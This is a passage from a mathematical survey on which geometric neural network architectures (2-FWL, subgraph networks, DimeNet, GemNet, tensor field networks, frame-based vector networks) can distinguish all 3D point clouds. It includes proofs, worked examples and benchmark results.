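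Hordan, Amir and Dym solve this with richer edge labels. For particles $i$ and $j$, they treat the two positions relative to the centre and the two velocities as four arrows from the origin, and label the edge with the distances between their tips. They also label each particle with its speed. In the example, the distance between the tips of the first particle's position and velocity arrows is 0 in one case and $\sqrt2$ in the other. Three rounds of 2-FWL on this graph are complete. The proof adapts the cone argument, but the three reference arrows can be any mix of positions and velocities. Other vectors, such as forces, and labels such as atomic numbers can also be added.

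The output can also be a vector, such as a molecule's dipole moment. For a vector that describes the whole cloud, Li and colleagues use the sum $\sum_m g(h_m)\,x_m$, where $x_m$ is the position of point $m$ relative to the centre, $h_m$ is its final feature and $g$ is a small neural network. The sum rotates with the cloud because rotation doesn't change the numbers $g(h_m)$. For this method to be universal, $h_m$ should determine the whole cloud and the place of $m$ in it. Li and colleagues did not claim this for 2-F-DisGNN with three rounds, because a single point's feature might contain too little information.

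The cone argument suggests that the final colour of a single pair determines the cloud. Suppose we fix two points $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are not in line with the centre, and choose only $x_3$ to make the cone as small as possible. The cone is still empty, because a point $w$ inside it would give a smaller cone with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Predicting how particles move requires one output vector for each particle. Hordan, Amir and Dym compute the new position of particle $i$ as

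$$x_i^{\text{out}}=x_i+\psi_1(c_{ii})\,v_i+\sum_k\psi_2(c_{ik})\,(x_k-x_i)+\sum_{k\neq i}\psi_3(c_{ik})\,v_k,$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the final feature of the pair and the $\psi$'s are small neural networks. The new velocity has a similar formula without the leading $x_i$. How strongly particle $k$ influences particle $i$ can depend on both particles and on all the others, and a pair feature can store exactly this. They prove that with five rounds and $12n+1$ numbers per pair, these formulas approximate every continuous function whose output rotates, moves and renumbers along with the input. The proof first shows that every polynomial with these symmetries has this form, with polynomial coefficients, and then that the network can approximate the coefficients.

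### What the proofs assume

All completeness proofs for 2-FWL and 3-FWL assume that the graph joins every pair of points. The barycentre formula sums all squared distances from a point, so it gives a wrong result if one is missing. The cone argument also needs every point to appear in all three lists, because it deletes each point from all of them once that point has a position. Li and colleagues warn that joining all pairs can require too much computation for large structures such as proteins, and Hordan, Amir and Dym state that their theorems do not directly apply when the graph has a cutoff. However, Delle Rose and colleagues note that their proof also works for clouds with repeated points.

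The proofs also treat distances as exact numbers. HASH gives different colours to two distances that differ in any digit, while on a computer even rotating a molecule changes the last digits of its coordinates. A literal test would therefore treat the rotated copy as a different molecule. A continuous network avoids this problem, but the reconstruction also depends on exact distances. With a wedge of only one degree, the planar algorithm may need 181 repetitions, and a single wrong choice between mirror positions deletes the wrong entry and can cause errors in all later steps. No network runs this algorithm, so the risk for a network is that its outputs for different clouds are almost equal.

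Finally, aggregation has to be injective. The theorem of Hordan, Amir and Dym guarantees this for smooth functions, but not for ReLU. They tested networks of both kinds, with random parameters and one number per pair of nodes, on 600 pairs of ordinary graphs that 2-FWL can separate and 1-WL cannot. The networks with smooth functions separated all 600 pairs, although some outputs differed by only about $10^{-12}$. The ReLU network failed to separate some pairs, but separated all 600 when it had 15 numbers per pair of nodes.

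## Are networks with weaker aggregation than 2-FWL less able to distinguish point clouds?

Weaker aggregation than 2-FWL makes networks less able to distinguish ordinary graphs, but not three-dimensional point clouds if the network joins every pair of points. Li and colleagues proved the point cloud result in their 2024 paper on completeness. It covers subgraph networks, which run message passing on several copies of a cloud with a different point marked in each copy, and three models for molecules, DimeNet, SphereNet and GemNet.

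### What each update collects

2-FWL networks, subgraph networks and DimeNet all store a feature $h_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of points. They update it by combining the old feature with a multiset that has one entry for each third point $k$, and they differ only in what these entries contain.

| Network | Entry for each third point $k$ |
|---|---|
| 2-FWL network | $(h_{ik},\,h_{kj})$ |
| Subgraph network | $(h_{ik},\,d_{kj})$ |
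| DimeNet | $(h_{ki},\,d_{kj})$ |

DimeNet's own formula contains an angle instead of $d_{kj}$. It collects $h_{ki}$ together with the angle $\theta$ at point $i$ between the directions to $k$ and $j$. But $h_{ki}$ determines the distance $d_{ki}$, because the feature started from that distance, and $h_{ij}$ likewise determines $d_{ij}$. The cosine rule then gives the third side of the triangle:

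$$d_{kj}^2=d_{ki}^2+d_{ij}^2-2\,d_{ki}\,d_{ij}\cos\theta.$$

So collecting the angle amounts to collecting $d_{kj}$.

A distance contains much less information than a learned feature, and it stays the same in every round. In the last round of the cone argument for 2-FWL, the list of distances for the pair $(x_3,x_2)$ is available only through the second learned feature. The argument therefore doesn't work for subgraph networks or DimeNet, and until 2024 it was unclear whether they were complete.

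Conversely, a 2-FWL network can imitate any network that collects $(h_{ik},d_{kj})$, because $h_{kj}$ determines $d_{kj}$. Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that their networks on tuples of points can imitate DimeNet and GemNet.

### Subgraph networks on ordinary graphs

A subgraph network makes one copy of the graph for each node $i$, marks $i$ in that copy, and runs message passing on every copy. The feature $h_{ij}$ belongs to node $j$ in the copy where $i$ is marked. The network then pools the features of all copies into one output.

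Colour refinement can't separate the hexagon from the two triangles, but it can once one node is marked. After one round, the marked node's two neighbours share a colour that no other node has. In the triangles these two nodes are next to each other, while in the hexagon each is next to a node that isn't a neighbour of the marked node. The colours they collect in the second round therefore differ between the two graphs.

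On sparse graphs this takes much less computation than 2-FWL. For $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, a layer sends about $2nm$ messages, while a 2-FWL update combines $n^3$ pairs of features. With 20 nodes and 21 edges, that is 840 messages compared with 8,000 pairs.

*From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) extends the idea to several marks. Its tests mark $l$ nodes in every possible way and run a $k$-WL test on each marked copy. With one marked node per copy, the networks can't distinguish more graphs than 2-FWL can. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* that these networks can't match 2-FWL either, which had been an open question.

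Zhang and colleagues also compared the subgraph networks with each other. In the basic update, node $j$ in copy $i$ collects only the features of its neighbours in the same copy. Many networks also use information from other copies. At the end, a network can either pool each copy into one feature and then combine the copies, or pool each node's features across copies and then combine the nodes. These choices lead to exactly six levels of expressive power.

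| Class | Added to the basic update of $h_{ij}$ | What the network pools first | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | each copy | NGNN, ID-GNN |
| 2 | nothing | each node | OSAN |
| 3 | $h_{jj}$, node $j$'s feature in its own copy | each copy | GNN-AK |
| 4 | $h_{jj}$ | each node | |
| 5 | $h_{kj}$ for all nodes $k$ | either | ESAN, SUN |
| 6 | $h_{kj}$ for the neighbours $k$ of $i$ | either | ReIGN(2) |

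Each class is strictly stronger than the ones above it, except that classes 2 and 3 are incomparable, as each can distinguish some graphs that the other cannot. Class 6 is still strictly weaker than 2-FWL.

### Why marking a node doesn't match 2-FWL

The proofs use a version of the game that Cai and colleagues introduced. In each of the two graphs, the players put one marker on a node $i$ and another on a node $j$. The first player wins if the marked nodes ever look different in the two graphs, for example if an edge joins them in only one graph.

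In each turn of the 2-FWL game, the players select a new node $k$ in one graph and a matching node $k'$ in the other. The first player decides which of the two markers to move there only after both nodes are chosen, so the second player needs a $k'$ that matches $k$ in relation to both marked nodes. This requirement corresponds to the two learned features in the entry $(h_{ik},h_{kj})$.

In the game for subgraph networks, the first player must choose which marker to move before the players select the nodes. If the first player chooses the marker on $j$, the new nodes must be neighbours of the old ones, and afterwards only the relation to $i$ matters. The second player therefore has fewer conditions to meet than in the 2-FWL game and survives on more pairs of graphs.

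Zhang and colleagues used this to build counterexamples with a construction that Fürer published in 2001. It converts an underlying graph into two graphs that differ only by a twist. To expose the twist, the first player has to surround the twisted edge with markers. For each pair of tests, Zhang and colleagues designed an underlying graph in which only the stronger test allows enough moves to do this.

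Separating the two features and restricting $k$ to neighbours both lose information relative to 2-FWL. Zhang and colleagues also defined a version of 2-FWL in which $k$ ranges only over $i$, $j$ and their neighbours but the two features stay together. It takes less computation than full 2-FWL, about as much as a subgraph network, and it is strictly stronger than all six classes and strictly weaker than full 2-FWL.

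These differences affect some simple tasks. Networks in class 1 can't always identify cut vertices, the nodes whose removal splits a graph into pieces, but adding $h_{jj}$ lets them do so. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to count rings of six nodes. The mean absolute error was 0.106 for GNN-AK (class 3), 0.055 for SUN (class 5) and 0.019 for their own network in class 6. The 2-FWL network of Maron and colleagues got 0.017, but a variant of the class 6 network with one extra term did slightly better, at 0.015. The test that matches a network limits what it can learn in principle, but the ranking of the tests doesn't always predict which network will do better after training.

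### How a marked point makes message passing complete

Distance message passing can reconstruct any point cloud in which two colour classes have different centres. Li and colleagues noticed that marking a point provides a second reference point, because the marked point is a colour class of its own, unless it lies at the centre of the cloud.

Their simplest network based on this idea is GeoNGNN, a geometric version of NGNN from class 1. An inner network runs distance message passing on each marked copy and pools the result into a feature for the marked point. An outer network can then run distance message passing on the original cloud, starting from these features. Li and colleagues prove that GeoNGNN is complete if

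- it joins every pair of points,
- each copy contains the whole cloud,
- the inner network has at least five layers, and
- all sums are injective.

The outer network needs no layers at all, only the final pooling.

In the copy where $i$ has the mark, let $c$ be the centre of the cloud and $r_j$ the distance from $c$ to point $j$. The features contain more information after each layer:

| After layer | The feature of point $j$ determines |
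|---|---|
| 1 | $d_{ij}$, its distance from the marked point |
| 2 | $r_j$, its distance from the centre |
| 3 | $r_i$, and so the whole triangle of $i$, $c$ and $j$ |
| 4 | the triangle of $i$, $c$ and $k$ for every point $k$, with the distance $d_{jk}$ |
| 5 | everything that layer 4 gave each point $k$, with the distance $d_{jk}$ |

Layer 1 can identify point $j$'s distance from the marked point because only one point has the mark. Layer 2 uses the barycentre formula, which takes two rounds. In layer 3, point $j$ receives the marked point's feature, which contains $r_i$.

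Now draw a vertical axis through $c$ and $i$, with $c$ at height 0 and $i$ at height $r_i$. The triangle from layer 3 gives the height $z_j$ of point $j$ and its distance $\rho_j$ from the axis:

$$z_j=\frac{r_j^2+r_i^2-d_{ij}^2}{2r_i},\qquad \rho_j=\sqrt{r_j^2-z_j^2}.$$

This restricts $j$ to a circle around the axis. Layer 4 adds the distances between points, which give the angle $\theta_{jk}$ between $j$ and $k$ around the axis:

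$$\cos\theta_{jk}=\frac{\rho_j^2+\rho_k^2+(z_j-z_k)^2-d_{jk}^2}{2\rho_j\rho_k}.$$

The cosine is the same whether $k$ is clockwise or anticlockwise from $j$. Once the position of $j$ is fixed, each other point therefore has at most two possible positions, which are mirror images in the plane through $i$, $c$ and $j$.

The rest of the proof is the same as for clouds in the plane, starting from the empty wedge between the two points $j$ and $k$ with the smallest nonzero angle between them. The argument uses the lists of both $j$ and $k$, which requires a fifth layer. If all angles are 0 or 180 degrees, the cloud lies in a plane and a single list determines the position of every point.

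The weaker entry $(h_{ik},d_{kj})$ is enough here because the two reference points are fixed within a copy. The lists of all points refer to the same axis, so the network can combine them directly, but in the cone argument for 2-FWL the reference points differ from pair to pair.

If the marked point is at the centre, there is no axis and the copy may not determine the cloud. But any cloud of two or more different points has a point away from the centre. The pooled feature of a copy determines $r_i$, so we can find a copy with $r_i>0$ and reconstruct the cloud from it.

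One such copy is enough, but the network runs all of them because there is no good way to choose one. Choosing by number would make the result depend on how the points are numbered. A geometric rule, such as taking the point farthest from the centre, can tie points that play different roles, and its choice can change abruptly when the points move slightly.

The proof also confirms that 2-FWL is complete, since 2-FWL can simulate the updates of every copy. This simulation takes more rounds than the three in the proof by Delle Rose and colleagues.

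### One marked copy of the six-point clouds

Without a mark, all twelve points in the two clouds from the icosahedron, $\pm u,\pm v,\pm w$, have the same colour in every round. If we mark $u$ in both clouds, the other points have three colours after one layer, according to their distance from $u$: $v$ and $w$ are near (distance 2), $-v$ and $-w$ are far ($2\varphi\approx3.236$), and $-u$ is opposite (about 3.804). These colours are the same in both clouds.

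In the second layer, $v$ collects the following colours and distances.

| Other point | Its colour after layer 1 | Distance from $v$ in cloud A | Distance from $v$ in cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | marked | 2 | 2 |
| $w$ | near | 2 | 3.236 |
| $-w$ | far | 3.236 | 2 |
| $-v$ | far | 3.804 | 3.804 |
| $-u$ | opposite | 3.236 | 3.236 |

Both columns contain the same distances: 2 twice, 3.236 twice and 3.804 once. But the two near points are 2 apart in cloud A and 3.236 apart in cloud B, so the feature of $v$ differs after two layers, and the pooled outputs can differ too. In A, the marked point and its two near points form an equilateral triangle with side 2, and B has no such triangle.

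The formulas from the proof put $v$ and $w$ at height 0.851 above the centre and at distance 1.701 from the axis through $u$ in both clouds. They put the angle between $v$ and $w$ around the axis at 72° in A and 144° in B. We can place $v$ at 0° and $w$ at 72° or 144°. Then $-v$ and $-w$ must lie half a turn around the axis from $v$ and $w$, and $-u$ is on the axis. Here the lists fix every position directly, without the wedge argument.

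### The hierarchy collapses on point clouds

GeoNGNN without outer layers is complete even though it belongs to the weakest of the six classes. Li and colleagues defined geometric versions of all the other subgraph networks by adding the distance wherever a network collects features from neighbours. For example, class 6 collects $(h_{kj},d_{ik})$ as well as $(h_{ik},d_{kj})$. Each of these networks can imitate GeoNGNN by ignoring its additional inputs. Networks that pool by node first also need one more layer, in which the marked point of each copy gathers the features of the whole copy. All geometric subgraph networks that collect features from neighbours are therefore complete under the same conditions, though they may need slightly more layers.

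So the six classes, and the 2-FWL networks above them, all distinguish the same point clouds in three dimensions. When every pair of points is joined, they also handle the same number of entries per layer. A subgraph network then has $n$ copies with about $n^2$ messages each, so it loses the advantage it has on sparse graphs.

GeoNGNN gives mirror images the same output because it uses only distances. Li and colleagues also built a variant, GeoNGNN-C, that separates them. In the copy where $k$ is marked, it gives the distance between $i$ and $j$ the sign of the triple product $(x_i\times x_j)\cdot x_k$, with positions relative to the centre. This sign settles the one choice between mirror images that the original proof leaves open. GeoNGNN-C is complete when point clouds count as the same only if they differ by rotation, translation and renumbering. In a test on 466,000 structures of molecules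 with one chiral centre (an atom whose arrangement of neighbours has a left-handed and a right-handed form), it identified the handedness correctly in 98.0% of cases. The best model, which was designed for such tasks, reached 98.9%.

### How DimeNet, SphereNet and GemNet imitate GeoNGNN

DimeNet's entry $(h_{ki},d_{kj})$ differs from GeoNGNN's entry $(h_{ik},d_{kj})$ only in the order of the indices of $h$, but $h_{ik}$ and $h_{ki}$ can contain different information. For GeoNGNN, $h_{ik}$ describes point $k$ in the copy of $i$.

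Two DimeNet layers can do the work of one GeoNGNN layer:

1. The first layer copies $h_{ji}$ into the feature of $(i,j)$. Among the entries that $(i,j)$ collects, the one for $k=j$ is $(h_{ji},0)$. It is the only one with distance 0, unless two points coincide, so the layer can pick it out.
2. After that, each $h_{ki}$ also contains the old $h_{ik}$. The second layer uses this part and collects exactly the entries $(h_{ik},d_{kj})$.

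DimeNet's final pooling also has the indices in the opposite order, which takes one more layer to correct. Imitating five inner layers this way takes eleven DimeNet layers, regardless of the size of the cloud.

The first step works only if the update for $(i,j)$ includes the end points $k=i$ and $k=j$. The published DimeNet and GemNet leave them out, so the theorem applies to slightly changed versions. Li and colleagues don't show that the original versions are incomplete, and another proof might not need the end points. The theorem also requires the model to store a feature for every pair of points and collect entries from every point, but in practice all three models use a cutoff.

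SphereNet extends DimeNet with features for single points and an azimuth, an angle that measures how far a third point is rotated around the line through $i$ and $j$. Li and colleagues leave out the azimuth because it changes under reflection and their definition of completeness treats mirror images as the same. Without it, SphereNet can still reproduce DimeNet by ignoring the features for single points, so it is complete, as DimeNet is. With the azimuth, SphereNet can separate at least as many clouds. The theorem doesn't establish whether the full SphereNet can separate every chiral molecule from its mirror image.

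GemNet collects entries for pairs of points instead of single points. For each $a$ and $b$, it combines the feature $h_{ab}$ with several distances and angles, including the dihedral angle between the plane through $i,j,b$ and the plane through $j,b,a$. If a layer uses only the entries with $b=i$, it performs DimeNet's update. GemNet is therefore complete too, even without its dihedral angles. With 20 points and all pairs joined, a GemNet layer handles $20^4=160{,}000$ entries and a DimeNet layer only 8,000, although both networks can distinguish the same clouds.

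### Do few degrees of freedom explain the collapse?

Li and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy collapses because distance matrices are much more restricted than arbitrary weighted graphs. Twenty points have 190 distances between them, but their shape has only $3\cdot20-6=54$ degrees of freedom. In a weighted graph, all 190 edge weights could vary independently.

The number of degrees of freedom is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Distance message passing works on the same restricted matrices and is still incomplete. Unweighted graphs with a given number of nodes have no degrees of freedom, since there are only finitely many of them, yet for every fixed $k$ there are some that $k$-FWL can't distinguish.

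The type of restriction is a more plausible explanation. Squared distances have the form $|x_i|^2+|x_j|^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j$, so in three dimensions the matrix of squared distances has rank at most 5, however many points there are. The adjacency matrices of graphs have no such limit. Li and colleagues mention low rank, but their proof relies on the barycentre formula and mirror positions instead.

The dimension of the space matters, because the hierarchy holds again when there are enough dimensions. Take two graphs with $n$ nodes that a subgraph network confuses and 2-FWL separates. Turn each into a cloud in $n-1$ dimensions, with one distance for edges and another for all other pairs, as with the rook and Shrikhande graphs. A geometric subgraph network on these clouds collects the features of neighbours and non-neighbours separately. Zhang and colleagues proved that collecting features from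 all nodes adds no power to a layer that already collects them from neighbours, so the geometric network confuses the two clouds, while 2-FWL still separates them.

The two-reference argument already fails in four dimensions, where the distances from the centre and the marked point leave a sphere of possible positions instead of a circle. This doesn't prove that subgraph networks are incomplete there. Li and colleagues have no theorem for dimensions above three, and no general result on how the rank of a distance matrix limits the power a test needs.

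The collapse concerns only which point clouds a network can distinguish. Li and colleagues found clear differences in accuracy between equally complete models, and they suggest that generalisation may now limit these models more than expressive power does.

### A test on seventeen pairs of clouds

Li and colleagues also tested the networks on 17 pairs of clouds that distance message passing cannot tell apart. Six pairs come from the vertices of a dodecahedron, one from an icosahedron, two from a cube combined with an octahedron, and one from two cubes of different sizes. The other seven combine such shapes on concentric spheres. Each network had to learn to classify the two clouds in a pair, with every point connected to every other.

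| Network | Proved complete by Li and colleagues | 10 single pairs | 7 combined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | no, it is incomplete | 0% | 0% |
| Their own distance message passing network | no, it is incomplete | 0% | 0% |
| DimeNet | yes, with end points | 100% | 100% |
| GeoNGNN | yes | 100% | 100% |
| PaiNN | no | 100% | 100% |
| MACE | no | 100% | 100% |

Dym and colleagues later ran the published GeoNGNN code with ten random starts on each of the 17 pairs and each of four pairs from Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's construction. The network classified both clouds correctly in all 210 runs.

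These results show that the networks can use their extra power on a real computer despite rounding, but they don't show that a network is complete. Li and colleagues point this out for PaiNN, which passes vectors, and MACE, which passes features of higher tensor order. Both got perfect scores, but the paper doesn't prove that either is complete with a fixed tensor order.

Seventeen pairs are a small sample, and Li and colleagues chose them because 1-WL with distances confuses them. A perfect score therefore shows only that a network is stronger than 1-WL with distances on these shapes, and the network could still fail on other pairs. On ordinary graphs, for example, subgraph networks separate the hexagon from the two triangles, a standard failure of colour refinement, but they still confuse some graphs that 2-FWL can separate. To find failures of PaiNN or MACE, if there are any, researchers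 would have to look for clouds that give all points the same vectors as well as the same distances.

Scoring by correct classifications can also count rounding errors as successes, as in the one run that a distance-only network passed in the tests of Dym and colleagues. For networks with random parameters, they used a stricter rule. They measured how much the output changed when they rotated and shifted a cloud and renumbered its points, and counted a pair as separated only if its two outputs differed by more than 1,000 times that amount. This rules out false successes from rounding, but the test still covers only the sampled pairs.

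## Can a network that stores features only for single points be complete?

A network that stores features only for single points can be complete if those features include vectors as well as numbers. 2-FWL and subgraph networks instead keep a feature for every pair of points. A network with one feature per point that uses only distances can't do better than 1-WL with distances, so it is incomplete in three dimensions. In November 2026, Dym and colleagues proved that two vectors per point are enough for completeness.

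### How vectors get past the limit of 1-WL

Place the centre of the cloud at the origin, and let each point $i$ add up the positions of the others, with weights that depend on distance:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\neq i} w(d_{ij})\,x_j.$$

This vector rotates with the cloud, and its length is invariant. The length alone separates the stacked triangles from the flat hexagon, which 1-WL with distances cannot tell apart. Let the weight be 1 at distance 1 and 0 otherwise. The vector at every point in either cloud is then the sum of two vectors of length 1. These are 120 degrees apart in the hexagon, so their sum has length 1, and 60 degrees apart in the triangles, so their sum has length $\sqrt3$.

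The proof that 1-WL limits message passing assumes that the update at a point depends only on its neighbours' features and distances. The squared length of $y_i$ contains more:

$$|y_i|^2=\sum_{j,k\neq i} w(d_{ij})\,w(d_{ik})\;x_j\cdot x_k.$$

The dot product $x_j\cdot x_k$ depends on the distance between two neighbours $j$ and $k$ of $i$, which 1-WL does not collect together with the distances from $j$ and $k$ to $i$. With twenty points, the double sum of these products over $j$ and $k$ has 361 terms, but the network computes it by adding only 19 vectors. The total doesn't determine the individual terms, so this doesn't prove that the network is complete.

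Han and colleagues divide the networks that do this into two families. The first, which includes EGNN and PaiNN, uses ordinary vectors. EGNN moves each point along a weighted sum of the vectors between it and its neighbours, then computes the next messages from the new distances. The second family, which includes Tensor Field Networks and SEGNN, also uses higher-order tensors.

### What higher orders add

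The vectors to three neighbours in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees add up to zero, however the triangle is turned. Features of higher order can avoid this cancellation. A feature of order $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$ numbers, which are polynomials of degree $\ell$ in the components of a direction. For a direction at angle $\theta$ in the plane, two of these numbers are proportional to $\cos\ell\theta$ and $\sin\ell\theta$. At order 3, each of the three neighbours contributes $\cos3\theta=1$, so they add up to 3. If the triangle turns by 10 degrees, each contributes $\cos30°\approx0.87$. The sums at orders 1 and 2 don't change when the triangle turns in its plane. Likewise, detecting how a regular polygon with $k$ corners is turned takes order $k$.

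*Tensor field networks* (Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues, 2018) introduced layers that take and return features of any order. To combine two features, a layer multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and combines the products into features of different orders. Two vectors give nine products, which become the dot product (one number of order 0), the cross product (three numbers of order 1) and five numbers of order 2. Features of orders $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ can produce orders up to $\ell_1+\ell_2$, so a network can reach high orders by multiplying features.

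### Tensor networks are complete if the order can grow

Dym and Maron (2020), in *On the Universality of Rotation Equivariant Point Cloud Networks*, approximate a continuous invariant function with a Tensor Field Network of high enough order in three steps:

1. On a closed and bounded set of clouds, invariant polynomials in the coordinates can approximate the function as closely as one likes.
2. With high enough orders, the features contain all the ingredients of any polynomial $p$ of degree $D$ that ignores translation and numbering. That is, $p(X)=\Lambda(f(X))$, where $f$ collects the features and $\Lambda$ is a linear map. At this stage $\Lambda$ may depend on the choice of axes.
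3. If $p$ is invariant, averaging over all rotations $R$ doesn't change it. Let $\rho(R)$ be the matrix by which $R$ acts on the features. Then

$$p(X)=\int p(RX)\,dR=\int\Lambda\big(\rho(R)f(X)\big)\,dR=\bar\Lambda\big(f(X)\big),$$

where $\bar\Lambda$ is the average of $\Lambda$ over all rotations. This averaged map no longer depends on the axes, so the network can use it as its final layer.

The ingredients in step 2 are products of positions, summed over points. Dym and Maron build them with a very simple layer that stores one tensor $T_i$ per point and has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

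$$T_i^{\text{new}}=a\,(x_i\otimes T_i)+b\sum_k\,(x_k\otimes T_k).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every component of the position multiplies every entry of the tensor, so each layer triples the number of entries. A polynomial of degree $D$ needs products of up to $D$ positions. The network stores features only for single points, but its tensors grow with the degree. The proof does not give the degree that a cloud of $n$ points requires.

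### What degree do polynomials need?

Hordan, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds*, gave the first answer in October 2026. Let $D$ be the smallest degree for which the invariant polynomials of degree at most $D$ separate all non-congruent clouds of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. If mirror images count as congruent, then

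$$\frac{n^2}{4}-1\ \le\ D\ \le\ 6dn^2-4dn-d(d-1)(n-1).$$

For twenty points in space, $D$ is between 99 and 6,846. Both bounds grow as $n^2$, but the upper bound remains about 70 times the lower.

The lower bound comes from a flat cloud. Place a regular polygon with 11 corners and one with 9 corners on the same circle. Turn the first anticlockwise by an angle $t$ and the second clockwise by $t$. The shape changes at first, but at $t=2\pi/99$, or about 3.6 degrees, the cloud is congruent to the original. (Rotating the original by ten times that angle gives the same set of points.)

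Every coordinate of the cloud is a combination of $\cos t$ and $\sin t$, so a polynomial of degree $D$ in the coordinates is a sum of waves in $t$ with at most $D$ oscillations per full turn. An invariant polynomial repeats every $1/99$ of a turn, so it is either constant in $t$ or contains a wave with at least 99 oscillations per turn. A constant polynomial can't separate the shapes, so the degree must be at least 99.

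For the upper bound, Hordan and colleagues construct a polynomial in the dot products between points that separates two given clouds $X$ and $Y$. If three points and the centre don't lie in one plane, the rows of those three points determine the rest of the dot product matrix. After numbering these points first, we need a polynomial $\chi$ that is 1 on the matrix of $X$, 0 or 1 on all its renumberings, and 0 on the matrix of $Y$ under every numbering. Summing $\chi$ over all numberings gives an invariant polynomial that is at least 1 on $X$ and 0 on $Y$.

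For twenty points, $\chi$ is a product of these factors:

- Three factors of degree up to 780 check that each of the three rows has the right values in some order.
- Another 57 factors of degree up to 19 check the individual entries. (Three rows have 60 entries, and three of them appear twice because the matrix is symmetric.)

The total degree is at most $3\cdot780+57\cdot19=3{,}423$. Each dot product is quadratic in the coordinates, so the degree in the coordinates is at most 6,846. If the polynomial must also separate mirror images, the bound rises by 3, to 6,849.

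These bounds are the sizes at which the polynomial proof guarantees that a tensor network is complete. For twenty points, a Tensor Field Network needs order 6,849 and 13,698 layers. A slightly modified version of MACE, which multiplies several features at once, needs one layer, order 3,424 and products of up to 19 features. In practice, MACE uses orders of about 3. Real networks are therefore far too small for the guarantee to apply, but the bounds are only sufficient, so a much smaller network might still be complete.

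### A network with two vectors per point

The network of Dym and colleagues uses only numbers and ordinary vectors. Let $x_i$ be the position of point $i$ relative to the centre, $r_i$ its distance from the centre and $q_i$ its label. The network has four steps:

$$h_i=\phi_0\big(q_i,r_i,\{\!\{(q_j,r_j,x_i\cdot x_j):j\}\!\}\big)$$

$$y_{i,k}=x_i+\sum_j\psi_k(h_i,h_j,x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j\qquad(k=1,2)$$

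$$z_i=\phi_1\big(g_i,\{\!\{(h_j,p_{ij}):j\}\!\}\big)$$

$$\text{output}=\phi_2\big(\{\!\{(h_i,z_i):i\}\!\}\big)$$

The first step is one round of distance message passing, since $r_i$, $r_j$ and $x_i\cdot x_j$ determine the distance $d_{ij}$. In the second step, the network builds two vectors for each point as weighted sums of positions. These vectors and their cross product form a frame, a set of three axes that rotates with the cloud. The third step measures the cloud in this frame. Here $g_i$ contains the squared lengths of the two vectors and their dot product, and $p_{ij}$ contains the dot products of $x_j$ with the three axes. The last step pools the results.

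Each step takes about $n^2$ operations, or 400 for twenty points, while a layer of the pair-based GeoNGNN handles 8,000 messages when it connects every pair of points. The network uses each $p_{ij}$ only while computing $z_i$, so it doesn't have to store the $p_{ij}$.

In the two six-point clouds from the icosahedron, for example, the points $v$ and $w$ are at distance 2 from $u$. Suppose the weights make $u$'s first vector $u$ itself and its second $u+v+w$. The squared length of the second vector is then 20.6 in cloud A and 14.1 in cloud B, so $g_i$ already distinguishes the clouds.

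### Why one good frame is enough

The proof takes two clouds that get the same output for every choice of functions and shows that they are congruent. Suppose that for some choice of weights, a point $i$ in the first cloud has two vectors that don't lie on one line. If the $\phi$'s are injective, equal outputs imply that some point $i'$ in the second cloud has the same $h$ and the same $z$ as $i$.

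The two frames then have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation carries one to the other. It can't be a reflection, because the third axis of each frame is a cross product. The points of the two clouds also have the same dot products with their frames, and those products determine their positions. The same rotation therefore carries every point of the first cloud to a point of the second with the same label.

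Earlier networks also used frames of this kind, but for some clouds the two vectors lie on one line at every point, whatever the weights. In the flat hexagon, for example, each corner's neighbours are in mirror-image positions on either side, so any weighted sum that treats the two sides equally lies on the line from the centre through the corner.

To find all such clouds, Dym and colleagues replace the points by their directions from the centre and colour each direction by the radii and labels of the points on that ray. The coloured set is balanced if, for every direction $u$, every angle and every colour, the directions of that colour at that angle to $u$ sum to a multiple of $u$.

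If a cloud isn't balanced, some point has a frame. Suppose the condition fails for some direction, angle and colour, and let $i$ be a point on the ray in that direction. Setting $\psi_1=0$ makes the first vector $x_i$. Let $\psi_2$ be $1/r_j$ for points with the chosen colour and angle, and 0 otherwise. The second vector is then $x_i$ plus a sum that doesn't lie on the line through $x_i$, so the two vectors form a frame. The weights can select these points because $h_j$ determines the colour of point $j$. Two points lie on the same ray exactly when their dot product equals the product of their distances from the centre, so the first step can collect what is on each ray.

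The stacked triangles aren't balanced, because at each corner the sum of the two nearest corners is off the line through that corner and the center. This separates them from the hexagon, even though the hexagon has no frame. That leaves only pairs in which both clouds are balanced.

### Balanced arrangements

John Leech classified the balanced sets in 1957 as a problem in physics. Imagine particles confined to a sphere that attract or repel each other with a force that depends only on distance. A set is balanced if it is in equilibrium under every such force law. Leech proved that there are just three kinds:

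- equally spaced points on a circle around the centre, including a single point and an opposite pair,
- a ring of at least three such points together with the two poles,
- sixteen sets made from the regular solids by taking the vertices, edge midpoints or face centres, or combinations of them, and projecting them onto the sphere.

The sets of the third kind have between 4 and 62 points, and all of them come from the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron. The cube and the dodecahedron don't need to be listed separately because their vertices are the face centres of the octahedron and the icosahedron, respectively.

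Dym and colleagues show that the list of all angles between directions identifies a balanced set, up to rotation. The network can compute this list by setting both $\psi$'s to zero, since each $p_{ij}$ then contains $x_i\cdot x_j$. The number of directions and the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs are almost enough to identify the set. With twelve directions, there are four possibilities.

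| Balanced set of twelve directions | Sum of squared dot products | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular 12-gon | 72 | 0.52 |
| Regular 10-gon with two poles | 54 | 0.62 |
| Edge midpoints of an octahedron | 48 | 1 |
| Vertices of an icosahedron | 48 | 1.05 |

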